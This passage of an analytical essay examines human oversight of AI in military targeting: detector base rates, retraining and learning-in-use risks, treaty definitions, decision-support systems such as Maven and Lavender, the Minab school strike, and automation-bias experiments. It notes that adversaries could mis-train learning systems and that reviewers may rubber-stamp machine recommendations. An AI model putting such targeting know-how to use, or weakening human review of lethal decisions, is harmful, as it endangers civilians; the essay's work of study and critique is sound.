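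An alert multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a tank by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-flag rate, which is 95% to 5%, or 19. Near the front, this raises the odds from 1:9 to 19:9, a probability of 68%. In the rear, it raises them from 1:99 to 19:99, a probability of 16%. Developers can measure the factor of 19 on a test range, but no test of the software can supply the starting odds, which depend on where it is used. To make alerts in the rear as reliable as those near the front, developers would have to cut the false-flag rate from 5% to about 0.45% without missing any more tanks.

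The operator gets little warning that the system is less reliable in the rear. Alerts come less than half as often there as they did near the front, but the operator is unlikely to see this as a sign of lower reliability.

This arithmetic applies to any detector, including hand-coded ones, but it matters more for learned recognisers because of where armies want to use them. Sari notes that automated weapons have so far mostly been used against targets such as missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Machine learning makes it practical to look for a wider set of targets in more mixed surroundings, where the starting odds are lower and vary from place to place.

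Sari also concludes that the duty to verify a target attaches to the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can fulfil it completely when switching the weapon on. By Sari's account, the International Committee of the Red Cross suggests that operators must complete the verification before launch. But before launch the commander of the drone has only a category, a test result and a guess about how many tanks are in the area. These give a probability for alerts in general, which is a weak basis for judging one vehicle that nobody has yet seen.

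### Retrained models

Training a model on images from a new place improves its performance there. When Eker and colleagues added real infrared images from the two new datasets to the training data, scores on those datasets rose from 50.8 to 67.5 and from 25.6 to 52.3. For the harder dataset, they needed only about a thousand new images. Performance on the original three datasets did not suffer, whereas Liezenga and colleagues' models became less accurate on images taken from the ground after extra training on drone footage. A likely reason is that Eker and colleagues kept the old images in the training data, while the other team's extra training used only new ones.

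Another of Shaya's experiments is more worrying for an army that updates its software in a hurry. A network that had seen 40 vehicle types from one angle could name 41% of them correctly from an angle 30 degrees away. Shaya then replaced half of the training images of 30 types with images from the new angle, but left the other ten types unchanged. The network now recognised the 30 types 81.1% of the time, but accuracy on the ten fell from 41% to 28.7%. With a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on the ten fell from 22.4% to 9%, and the network labelled nine in ten of their images as one of the 30 updated types. Some errors were inevitable because the network had to pick one of 40 names and could not answer "unknown", but random guessing would have put a smaller share of them on the updated types. Apparently the network had learned to treat the new angle as a sign that the vehicle was one of the 30.

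Something similar could happen to the invented drone. After a week in a new country, its developers have plenty of new images of enemy tanks, which everyone has been photographing, but almost none of the local farm machinery. They retrain the recogniser and test it on tanks, with excellent results. But it may now be more likely to mistake a tractor for a tank than it was before the update.

Retraining breaks the link between an approval and a fixed configuration, because each update creates a version that nobody has approved yet. What the operator has learned about the old version's mistakes may not apply to the new one. What the system treats as a match for the target description can also change, even if the wording of the description stays the same. The division of tasks between person and machine usually stays the same, but an update that raises or lowers the alert threshold changes how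 much of the sorting the machine does before a person sees anything.

How often the software needs updating depends partly on the enemy. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, the US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe a scenario that lawyers and engineers discussed at a symposium in May 2025. The enemy puts tyres on its tanks, the sensors no longer recognise the tanks, and the software needs an update, perhaps within hours. Under US Army rules, a weapon's original legal opinion becomes invalid if soldiers modify the weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects. McKee and Colclough want the Army to decide when retraining on new enemy tactics counts as such a change.

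This line is hard to draw. The update for tyres does not change the weapon's intended use, which is still to attack tanks. But if the retrained model also starts reporting lorries that carry tyres, the weapon's effects have changed a great deal, and only testing would reveal it.

### Learning in use

When software learns during a mission, there is no pause between versions for testing. In its 2016 study, the Defense Science Board listed "systems that learn" among the barriers to trust because they "will outgrow their initial verification and validation", the checks that a system meets its specification and does the job people need it for. The board asked how testing could help at all with systems that change themselves with each use, and how anyone could confirm that they were learning the right things.

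The Board also foresaw "teammate surprise". As a machine learns, its behavior drifts from what its operator expects, and the operator may find out in the middle of an operation. One remedy the Board proposed was to give people a training history of the machine, much as a new commander uses a soldier's rank and service record to judge what to expect. The other was for people and machines to rehearse missions together.

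Rehearsal is a better idea than a service record, although it goes out of date as soon as the machine learns something else. A service record works for soldiers because people have a lifetime's practice in guessing what other people learn from an experience. A log showing that the drone has seen 400 confirmed armoured vehicles gives people very little idea of what its parameters now respond to. The Board's own study warns that a machine's "reasoning" may follow a strikingly different path from a human decision-maker's.

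The study's third warning was that if a system adjusts itself according to what it encounters, an adversary might "mis-train" it by presenting it with misleading circumstances.

Learning in use can even change the division of tasks, which the other two kinds of model mostly leave alone. Suppose the drone adjusts its recogniser each time the operator confirms or rejects a vehicle. With a frozen model, pressing "confirm" settled one case. Now it also helps determine which objects the drone will report for the rest of the day, so the operator is training the drone without anyone having assigned that job. If a tired operator confirms two tractors, the drone will tend to report more tractors. The drone also increasingly reports only the kinds of object this operator tends to accept, and so takes over more of the choosing. The operator still approves every strike, so the mission counts as human-approved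 under every scheme.

There is still a case for letting weapons learn. The Board thought that adaptive software could discover useful patterns nobody had anticipated and would end up better suited to its users' missions, provided those users stopped expecting weapon systems to "just work" out of the box. A drone whose radio link is jammed cannot receive an update about tyres, so it will go on missing tanks unless it can adapt by itself. Some kinds of learning also do not affect the choice of target. A drone that learns to fly with a damaged wing changes how it gets to the farmland, but not what it classifies as an armoured vehicle. The objections apply fully only when the part of the system that learns also decides what counts as a target.

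### The dispute over "evolution"

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. They disagree about whether the ability to learn should in itself count against a weapon.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) includes learning among five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon: a lethal payload, no human intervention or control during the whole task, no way to stop the weapon once it has started, killing regardless of conditions and targets, and "evolution". Evolution means that the weapon learns by interacting with its environment and expands its functions and capabilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations". France's Defence Ethics Committee similarly includes the ability to change its own operating rules in its definition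 of a lethal autonomous weapon.

China's criterion is narrow. It does not cover frozen models or models that developers retrain between missions. Even a drone that learns in flight would probably fall outside it if the drone only got slightly better at finding tanks, because nobody would be surprised. The wording leaves open whose expectations count. An engineer who built the system to adapt may expect changes that would surprise the operator. China evidently saw the problem, since it asks in its paper for more specific criteria for both autonomy and evolution.

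The larger limitation is that the prohibition is aimed only at weapons with all five characteristics. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, reported at the time that China presented them as a package. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* reads the list the same way and concludes that a weapon lacking any one of the five could be autonomous as long as human involvement was "appropriate". A weapon that changes its own criteria for identifying targets would therefore escape the ban if people could switch it off. It might even qualify as "acceptable", a category for weapons that always remain under human control and that people can suspend at any time. A weapon that kills regardless of target and cannot be stopped would be intolerable even if its model never changed, so in practice "evolution" adds almost nothing to this ban, though it would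 matter much more as a criterion on its own.

The alternative is to define these weapons by what they do, whatever technique they use. Sari quotes the draft text that the chair of the UN talks circulated in June 2026. Its definition covers weapons that identify, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in, and does not mention learning. Sari also quotes definitions from the US Department of Defense and the Red Cross, which are likewise based on what the weapons do.

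This approach will not go out of date when engineers invent a new method, and it covers a crude weapon that kills indiscriminately by following three simple rules. It is also easier to enforce, because outsiders can sometimes find out what a weapon attacked but can rarely find out whether its parameters changed on the way. Its weakness, which most of the advisory bodies' schemes share, is that learning can change what the drone attacks without changing the drone's category.

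The two sides disagree over whether learning is objectionable in itself or only because it makes a weapon harder to predict and control. The second view is more convincing. It explains why learning to fly with a damaged wing seems harmless, and it also rules out using a frozen model in a country it wasn't trained for, which China's criterion would allow. But a rule based on this view must require people to review a weapon again after it changes, and a definition by function does not do that by itself.

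### Would freezing the model solve the problem?

A simple solution would be to prohibit learning during use and deploy only frozen models. How much this would achieve depends on what one assumes.

| Assumption | Frozen | Retrained between missions | Learning in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable division of tasks | Holds | Mostly holds | Fails if the operator's answers train the model |
| Predictable machine | Holds only in conditions like those of the tests | The same, and each update resets the operator's experience | Weakens as the mission goes on |
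| Shared target description | Not guaranteed | Can move with each update | Can move during the mission |
| Approval of a fixed configuration | Holds | Needs renewing after each update | Fails |

Freezing the software fully restores the value of an approval. Every drone in a batch flies with the version that passed the tests. If a drone hits a tractor, investigators can reproduce the mistake by running the same software on the recorded video. The operator's answers no longer train anything, and an enemy can no longer mis-train the drone during a mission, though the enemy can still try to deceive it.

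Freezing the model leaves the other problems in place. The networks that dropped to 22.8% in new scenes and 25.6 on unfamiliar drone footage had already stopped learning when they were tested. Freezing does not make the parameters readable or change the proportion of tanks among the vehicles on a road. It also makes one problem worse, because the enemy keeps adapting while the model does not. An army facing an inventive enemy will soon want to retrain its model. If updates then arrive every few hours, retraining differs from learning in use mainly because a person can examine each new version before it flies. That check is worth little unless the person has time to test the new version on tractors as well as tanks.

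A frozen model makes it easier to add safeguards around the software. For radar, Shaya suggests comparing the angle of each image, which the system always knows, with the angles in the training images for each type of vehicle, and passing the decision to an analyst when the gap is large. This doesn't require a better network, but it catches only differences that someone thought to measure, so a tank covered in tyres would pass the check. Commanders could also restrict a frozen model to areas where the mix of vehicles resembles the mix in the tests, but they would need to know roughly how many tanks are in the area, and they often send the drone to find that out.

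## Assisted mode: the machine recommends and a person decides

Militaries use the term "decision support" for software that recommends targets and leaves each decision to a person. Because the software does not fire weapons itself, assisted mode may well be the safest arrangement, provided the person can tell a bad recommendation from a good one in the time available.

### From sensor data to an approved target

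The best-known American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It then suggests the unit best placed to strike a target, the line of attack and the munitions.

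Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reported that between those steps the software classifies what it has found, and that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ranks the targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. The New York Times (2026) described a smaller role, in which Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly.

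Fixed sites such as barracks mostly go through an older process. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a target list that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, has built over decades and that military lawyers examine. Reviewers check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can request a software comparison of older and newer satellite images.

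Suppose the army in the drone example has a system like this at its headquarters, and a reviewer opens item 14 on the system's list. The screen shows a recent satellite image, a set of coordinates, the label "vehicle depot", a confidence score of 0.91, a proposed bomb and two paragraphs of legal reasoning.

The reviewer can check much of this, including whether the coordinates match the building in the image and whether the site is on the no-strike list. A standard calculation estimates whether the blast would reach the house next door.

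Checking that the building is a depot is much harder. The image shows a roof and a yard, and the label may come from a years-old record. If the screen lists three supporting sources, two of them may have copied the third. The reviewer also can't see what the software left off the list.

The legal check has the same weakness, because a lawyer normally takes the description of the target as given and asks whether attacking such a target would be lawful. A sound legal argument for bombing a depot does not apply if the building is actually a clinic. If software drafted the argument from the same record, the reviewer has more to read without any new evidence.

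These checks matter because the recommendations are often wrong. Military Times, citing Defense Department data, reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time. Even though we don't know the test conditions, that figure is too low for people to approve recommendations without checking them.

### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's output when it is right. As Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) recount in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected that output and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people.

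*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports experimental results from a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight grey images in succession, each for 0.65 seconds and each with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave its own opinion, which was random. The participant could change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

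In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants changed their answer in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after a disagreement only 53.8% of their final answers were right. In the second, with 423 people online, participants changed their answer in 67.3% of these cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. A robot that disagrees at random with people who are right 72% of the time is wrong in about 72% of those disagreements, so participants would have done better to ignore it.

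The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their minds in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65.1% with a machine that showed its verdict in a text box, which military software resembles much more closely.

The participants who changed their answers may have been acting sensibly, since it often makes sense to take a second opinion when unsure. In the first experiment, they had been about 49% confident in their original answers, compared with about 66% for those who kept theirs. The symbol had gone, so participants could check the robot only against a memory they didn't trust, and nobody had told them that the robot was guessing or how well they themselves were doing. The study shows most clearly how much a second opinion sways people who can't check it.

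In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to advice they can check for themselves. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then gave participants advice that they said came from an AI or a human analyst. They described each adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice.

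A moderate amount of knowledge about AI seems to make people most willing to follow its advice. Participants with a moderate background switched 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Some of the advice was right, so switching wasn't always a mistake, and these rates measure reliance more than bias. Participants also found the task hard, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would give 2.5.

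Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 future army officers, all cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Those rounds include ones where the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, the paper's statistical model puts the rates at about 8% and 18%.

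The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is hard to accept as a measure of aversion because the trial count appears to include rounds in which the algorithm's advice matched the person's initial answer, and keeping an answer in those rounds isn't aversion. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, about 1,560 easy rounds would have included advice, whether or not it matched the initial answer. The paper reports 1,592 trials, which is close to that total.

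Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how well a machine performs. But the experimenters had assigned right and wrong advice at random regardless of the description, so the cadets were responding to a label unrelated to the quality of the advice. In the field, trust based on such labels is only as reliable as the supplier's claims about testing.

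People's own accounts of their trust are more reassuring. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in war, several participants said they distrusted a computer's morals, and none reported following the robot blindly. However, people may defer to a machine without noticing, and someone who doubts a computer's ethics can still believe what it reports about a photograph.

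Cadets, students and online volunteers can't show how experienced targeting staff behave. Professionals know their equipment and can ask a colleague or request another image. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures. Real reviewers may therefore do better than these participants.

They may also do worse. The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than any army would tolerate. A reviewer at headquarters may see a hundred sound recommendations for each bad one, and a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The aircraft experiments also could not measure errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

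### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's army used two decision-support systems in Gaza. *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli–Palestinian outlet, reported that Gospel recommends buildings as targets and Lavender marks people as suspected militants. In April 2024, unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names, mainly to confirm that the person was male. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

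The army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues think the reports that reviewers made decisions in seconds were probably incorrect. Relying on later reporting by the Washington Post, they attribute the results to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Outsiders can't easily determine which explanation is right, but the two call for different remedies. More reviewers would help if the reviewers were rushed, but if commanders had chosen to act on weak evidence, a reviewer with an hour for each name would still have approved many of the same strikes.

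If the reported 10% error rate is accurate, a list of 1,000 names contains 100 people who should not be on it. Confirming that each person is male would remove very few of those 100.

### The pace of the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* puts the American total at more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI did in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that people kept the final decision on what to attack.

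A day has 86,400 seconds, so one reviewer with 1,000 targets has 86 seconds for each. Other assumptions give very different figures:

| Reviewers and hours | Time for each of 1,000 targets |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, 24 hours without a break | 86 seconds |
| Twenty reviewers, 24 hours without a break | 29 minutes |
| Twenty reviewers, one 12-hour shift each | 14 minutes |
| The same, with two reviewers for every target | 7 minutes |
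| Twenty reviewers, 12-hour shifts over four days | 58 minutes |

According to Kahn and colleagues, before the war the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with only twenty people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. That saves a lot of labor, but some of those 2,000 people must have noticed mistakes while they worked.

The last row of the table may be closest to what happened, because reviewers can start work before the bombing begins. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets within days after negotiations collapsed.

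A reviewer can easily work out in half an hour whether a bomb would damage the next street, but has little time to compare ten years of satellite images and search local websites. Few reviewers would do that for every target without a reason to be suspicious. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026) for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the time for review was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow.

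Speed can also save lives. The Washington Institute reports that AI cut the time for passing intelligence to American aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot about to fly within range of a missile battery would not want the warning delayed for review. There is usually time to review a strike on a building that has stood in the same place for decades, unless the attacker fears losing surprise.

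### The Minab school

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed. More than 120 days later, AP (2026) noted that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so most of the internal details come from unnamed officials.

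The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. By 2016, satellite images showed a barrier between the two and a separate entrance for the school. The American record still listed the site as military. According to The New Indian Express, an analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

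Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* summarises a CNN investigation, which found that the targeting system had also given more general warnings by flagging some records as out of date. Senior commanders approved strikes anyway because they were in a hurry. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) explains that analysts had begun to refresh the records, but started with mobile and more threatening targets and left fixed sites until later.

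Albergotti's sources were more forgiving of the reviewers. They thought the reviewers had little reason to doubt the record unless they compared old and new images. One of CNN's sources said the information was obviously old. Both accounts can be true if commanders knew about the warnings but the reviewers below them did not.

The New Indian Express reports that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, legal advisers and commanders reviewed the target. If five independent reviewers each had an even chance of catching a mistake, only about 3% of mistakes would get past all of them. But the later reviews may add almost nothing to the first if all five start from the same wrong record. At Minab, confidence in the military label reportedly stayed high throughout.

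Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm might have started from a different question, but it had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site.

How much AI was to blame for Minab is still disputed. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list, and former officials told Albergotti that people were at fault. Neither account describes a learned model misclassifying a school as a barracks, so Minab is poor evidence about how well machines recognize targets.

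Bloomberg found that some military personnel expected Maven to spot outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, these staff over-relied on Maven, counting on a check that Palantir had never undertaken to provide. They made an error of omission by taking the absence of an alert as a sign that the target was sound.

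The obvious remedy is to add the missing check by having software re-examine the intelligence behind a target. Albergotti argues that software could have prevented the strike, since even an internet search would have found the school. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that do this. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures and uses AI more widely to verify intelligence.

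These changes are sensible, but they give staff more reason to expect the software to catch mistakes, so staff may check less carefully whatever it passes. They need to know which mistakes it looks for. A program that compares satellite images would find a new wall, but would miss that a barracks had become a clinic if the outside hadn't changed.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the results afterwards. Without such checks, a military cannot know whether its tools make things better or worse. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) reviewed early American use of AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm rose after the AI was introduced, but that alone doesn't show that the AI caused the rise, because other things may have changed in the war at the same time.

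### When the recommender changes

The database behind Minab was wrong because it was not updated when the site changed. Updates to learned software can cause a different problem, because reviewers' experience with the old version may mislead them about the new one.

Suppose a recogniser often mistakes greenhouses for vehicle shelters, and reviewers learn to check for this error. An update fixes it but introduces a new error with grain silos. The reviewers keep checking for greenhouses and approve the silos without a closer look.

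A civilian study suggests that such habits can persist. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified images with the help of a biased AI kept making its errors after the experimenters took the AI away. The bias also spread to ambiguous images that fitted neither category better. The parallel is loose, because a targeting reviewer gets a new version of the software instead of losing it altogether. But announcing an update is probably not enough to change how people look at images.

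The reviewers' decisions can also affect the next version, because the log of approved and rejected targets provides labelled training examples with little extra work. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 objects as armoured vehicles, but 200 of them are tractors. Reviewers approve all 800 armoured vehicles and reject only half the tractors. The log now holds 900 approvals, and one in nine is a tractor labelled as an armoured vehicle.

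A model trained on that log will tend to report such tractors as tanks with more confidence, and these are the tractors that reviewers failed to recognise the first time. The reviewers and the software will agree more often, although neither has become better at telling tractors from tanks. An army that judges its software by how often reviewers approve the output would call the update a success. The log also has no record of tanks the software never reported, so retraining on it will not correct those misses.

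Developers could use only approvals that are confirmed by later evidence, such as photographs taken on the ground. Such evidence is slow to arrive and often never does. Holbrook and colleagues also suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice. Doing that for all 1,000 targets would use up much of the time that the software saves, but one in twenty would give 50 independent judgements, enough to tell whether reviewers and software agree because both are right.

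### Is the whole software chain a weapon?

Under the Pentagon's definition, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Maven, as Central Command describes its use in Iran, falls outside that definition because people decide on each strike. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that officials mistakenly think of the weapon as the drone or missile, when the choice of target increasingly happens in the software that directs it.

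CSIS would therefore apply the same test to any agent, whether it is built into a munition or runs as command software. It wants American forces to adopt such software sooner, under rules that cover it.

Under that wording, Maven would stay outside the category as long as a person has to approve each strike. But CSIS adds that the rules would then cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", a much broader category that could include a program that only ranks targets or sorts satellite photographs. The first version closes a gap that will open if armies stop requiring a person to approve strikes, while the second classifies a large part of military intelligence as weapons.

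The opposing view is that software is not a weapon if a person makes the decision, which is in keeping with Blanchard and Bruun's distinction between decision aids and autonomous weapons. One good reason to keep this distinction is that commanders have always relied on maps, informants and lists, and nobody calls a map a weapon because it led to an air strike. Another is that the distinction makes it harder for the person who approved an attack to blame the computer.

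The weakness of assisted mode as a category is that it depends on what counts as deciding. Suppose one system strikes every target it finds, while another runs the same software but waits for a reviewer who approves every target. Both would hit the same buildings, but only the first would count as an autonomous weapon.

It is better to classify decision aids separately from weapons but test them just as seriously, together with the people who use them. Airports already test screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into the scans they examine. During an exercise run at the pace of a real campaign, an army could slip 100 recommendations it knows to be wrong into its reviewers' queue. The reviewers are deciding if they stop 90 of them, but if they stop only three, the software is choosing the targets, even though a person has approved each one.

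## Collaborative mode: people and machines as a team

In collaborative mode, the person and the machine work at the same time and each adjusts to the other, whereas in assisted mode the machine finishes its part before the person begins. Robert Work called this collaboration "combat teaming" in his Third Offset strategy. Its best-known form today is a fighter pilot directing armed drones that fly themselves.

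Some writers use "teaming" more broadly. *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (Nurkin and Siegel, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, also applies the term to Project Maven's image analysis. The narrower meaning is more useful here because a pilot whose drone turns the wrong way has to deal with it at once, while a reviewer at a desk can ignore a bad recommendation.

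### What a team needs that a tool does not

In its 2016 study, the Defense Science Board argued that people and autonomous machines need common goals, and that each needs some understanding of what the other is trying to do. It gave the example of airliner accidents in the 1990s. In some of them, the crew was trying to stay on the descent path to the runway while the flight computer was carrying out a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away).

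The Board also wanted machines in a team to have four properties. It took the first three from "coactive design", a method that Matthew Johnson and colleagues published in 2014 for designing machines around the ways in which they and people depend on each other:

- Observable: the pilot can see what the drone is doing and what condition it is in.
- Predictable: the pilot can tell what it is likely to do next.
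- Directable: the pilot can correct or stop it in time.
- Auditable: the drone keeps a permanent record of the reasoning behind its actions, in a form people can understand.

Some of these are hard to achieve because a learned recogniser is opaque. For example, a log of its images and scores does not provide the record of reasoning that the Board asked for.

Explaining a system's suggestions does not always help. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, describe US Army simulations in which software suggested new routes to the operator of a convoy. Short written reasons made operators less likely to misuse the software, but extra information made them perform worse. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, cite an experiment in which twice as many people complied with a route planner's suggestions once they saw its reasons, but compliance helps only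 if the suggestions are good.

Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), mostly US Army researchers, describe two ways human teams check that they share a goal. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent in their own words. In a back brief, they explain in detail how they will carry out the mission. The researchers link the lack of such face-to-face briefings to the confusion at Nasiriyah, Iraq, in 2003, where an American A-10 attacked a Marine unit.

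A drone can do something similar by showing its planned route before it flies. It cannot restate what it counts as an armoured vehicle, but its software could show the pilot 20 borderline images and the label it gives each one. If a combine harvester is labelled as a tank, the pilot learns before take-off that the software can confuse the two.

### How tasks pass back and forth

A team might consist of a crewed fighter and two armed drones that fly ahead to look for armoured vehicles and the missile launchers that protect them. The US Air Force plans the same ratio, with 1,000 drones for 500 crewed fighters, according to New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history*.

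1. Before take-off, the pilot and planners set the search area, the permitted targets and what each drone should do if it loses contact.
2. The pilot orders the first drone to search the eastern fields, and its software works out a route.
3. The drone reports a possible launcher, and the pilot checks the image.
4. The pilot confirms the target. The drone flies into position while the pilot watches for enemy aircraft.
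5. The pilot authorises the shot.
6. An enemy fighter appears and the pilot is busy for 90 seconds. The second drone, which has just found a vehicle, keeps it in view and holds its request for a decision.
7. Jamming cuts the link to the first drone, which follows its lost-contact rule and flies to a meeting point without firing.

The first five steps would work with a machine that mostly just follows instructions. In the sixth, the software has to detect that the pilot is overloaded and change its own behaviour. If it gets this wrong, it either interrupts the pilot in a fight or fails to warn the pilot about a launcher that is about to fire.

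Barnes and colleagues want commanders to settle in advance who makes the final decision in each kind of situation. A drone, for example, should avoid a collision without asking. For an incoming missile, they describe defences that an operator can override until a time limit, after which the system fires automatically. They also insist that the software is always subordinate to its human supervisor, while admitting that a person may not have time to agree to each decision in a fast-changing fight. These claims are consistent only if subordination includes following rules that a person accepted beforehand.

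### From simulated dogfights to armed drones

Much of the early evidence that learned software can fly a fighter in combat came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In August 2020, eight teams entered programs in its simulated dogfights. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. The program had learned by trial and error in simulation and had its opponent's exact position, which no real aircraft has. It also made head-on gun attacks that training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. Because the human was the opponent, the contest provided a lot of evidence about the program's flying skill but very little about teamwork.

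DARPA then moved the work to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly with safety pilots on board. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the programme made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The X-62A fought practice dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, though DARPA did not announce who won. The safety pilots did not have to switch the software off during the dogfights.

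The same programme tried to measure pilots' trust. Researchers at the University of Iowa fitted a small jet with sensors to record the physiological responses of a pilot in the back seat. The software seemed to that pilot to be flying the jet, but a safety pilot in front was following its steering cues. DARPA described the method in 2021 without giving trust scores. Such sensors may show that a pilot is tense, but whether the pilot's trust is well calibrated also depends on how good the software is. Trust is poorly calibrated if a pilot is relaxed with bad software or nervous with good software.

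Experiments in which participants bet money come closer to measuring calibration. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), participants bet on whether an AI system's answers were right. The experimenters inserted one to nine wrong answers for which the system reported high confidence. Bets fell as the number of these answers rose, then levelled off. Participants later got better at judging which answers were right, but they still bet too little, and the team earned less. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) points out that people may also carry their expectations of an AI system into a quite different task. A pilot who has seen a drone fly well may therefore trust its recogniser too much.

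The drones are now entering production under the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports that the service expects to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave broad tactical orders to one Anduril YFQ-44A, and the drone's software worked out the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. The pilot was commanding the aircraft more than controlling it, and advocates of "meaningful human command" emphasise this difference.

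Live weapons tests are also under way. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that General Atomics' drone launched an air-to-air missile from its internal bay, nearly six months after the Anduril drone's first shot. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) explains that the target was virtual. Earlier flights with inert weapons had checked that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely, a basic test of directability. Rogoway's outlet, TWZ, has also reported that the X-62A's software used an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet acting as the enemy.

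These tests do not resolve the hardest parts of the invented mission. The Air Force still has to work out matters including weapons authorisation, electronic interference, lost communications and the limits of the drone's tactical autonomy, according to Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone*. Singsit's (2026) *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* reports that both drones are due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026.

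### How many drones can one person direct?

A common estimate of how many machines one person can handle uses two measurements. Interaction time is how long the person spends on one machine before turning to the next, and neglect time is how long that machine can then operate unattended. The estimate is the sum of the two divided by the interaction time. If each drone needs 20 seconds of attention and can then fly unattended for 100 seconds, one person can handle 120 divided by 20, or six drones.

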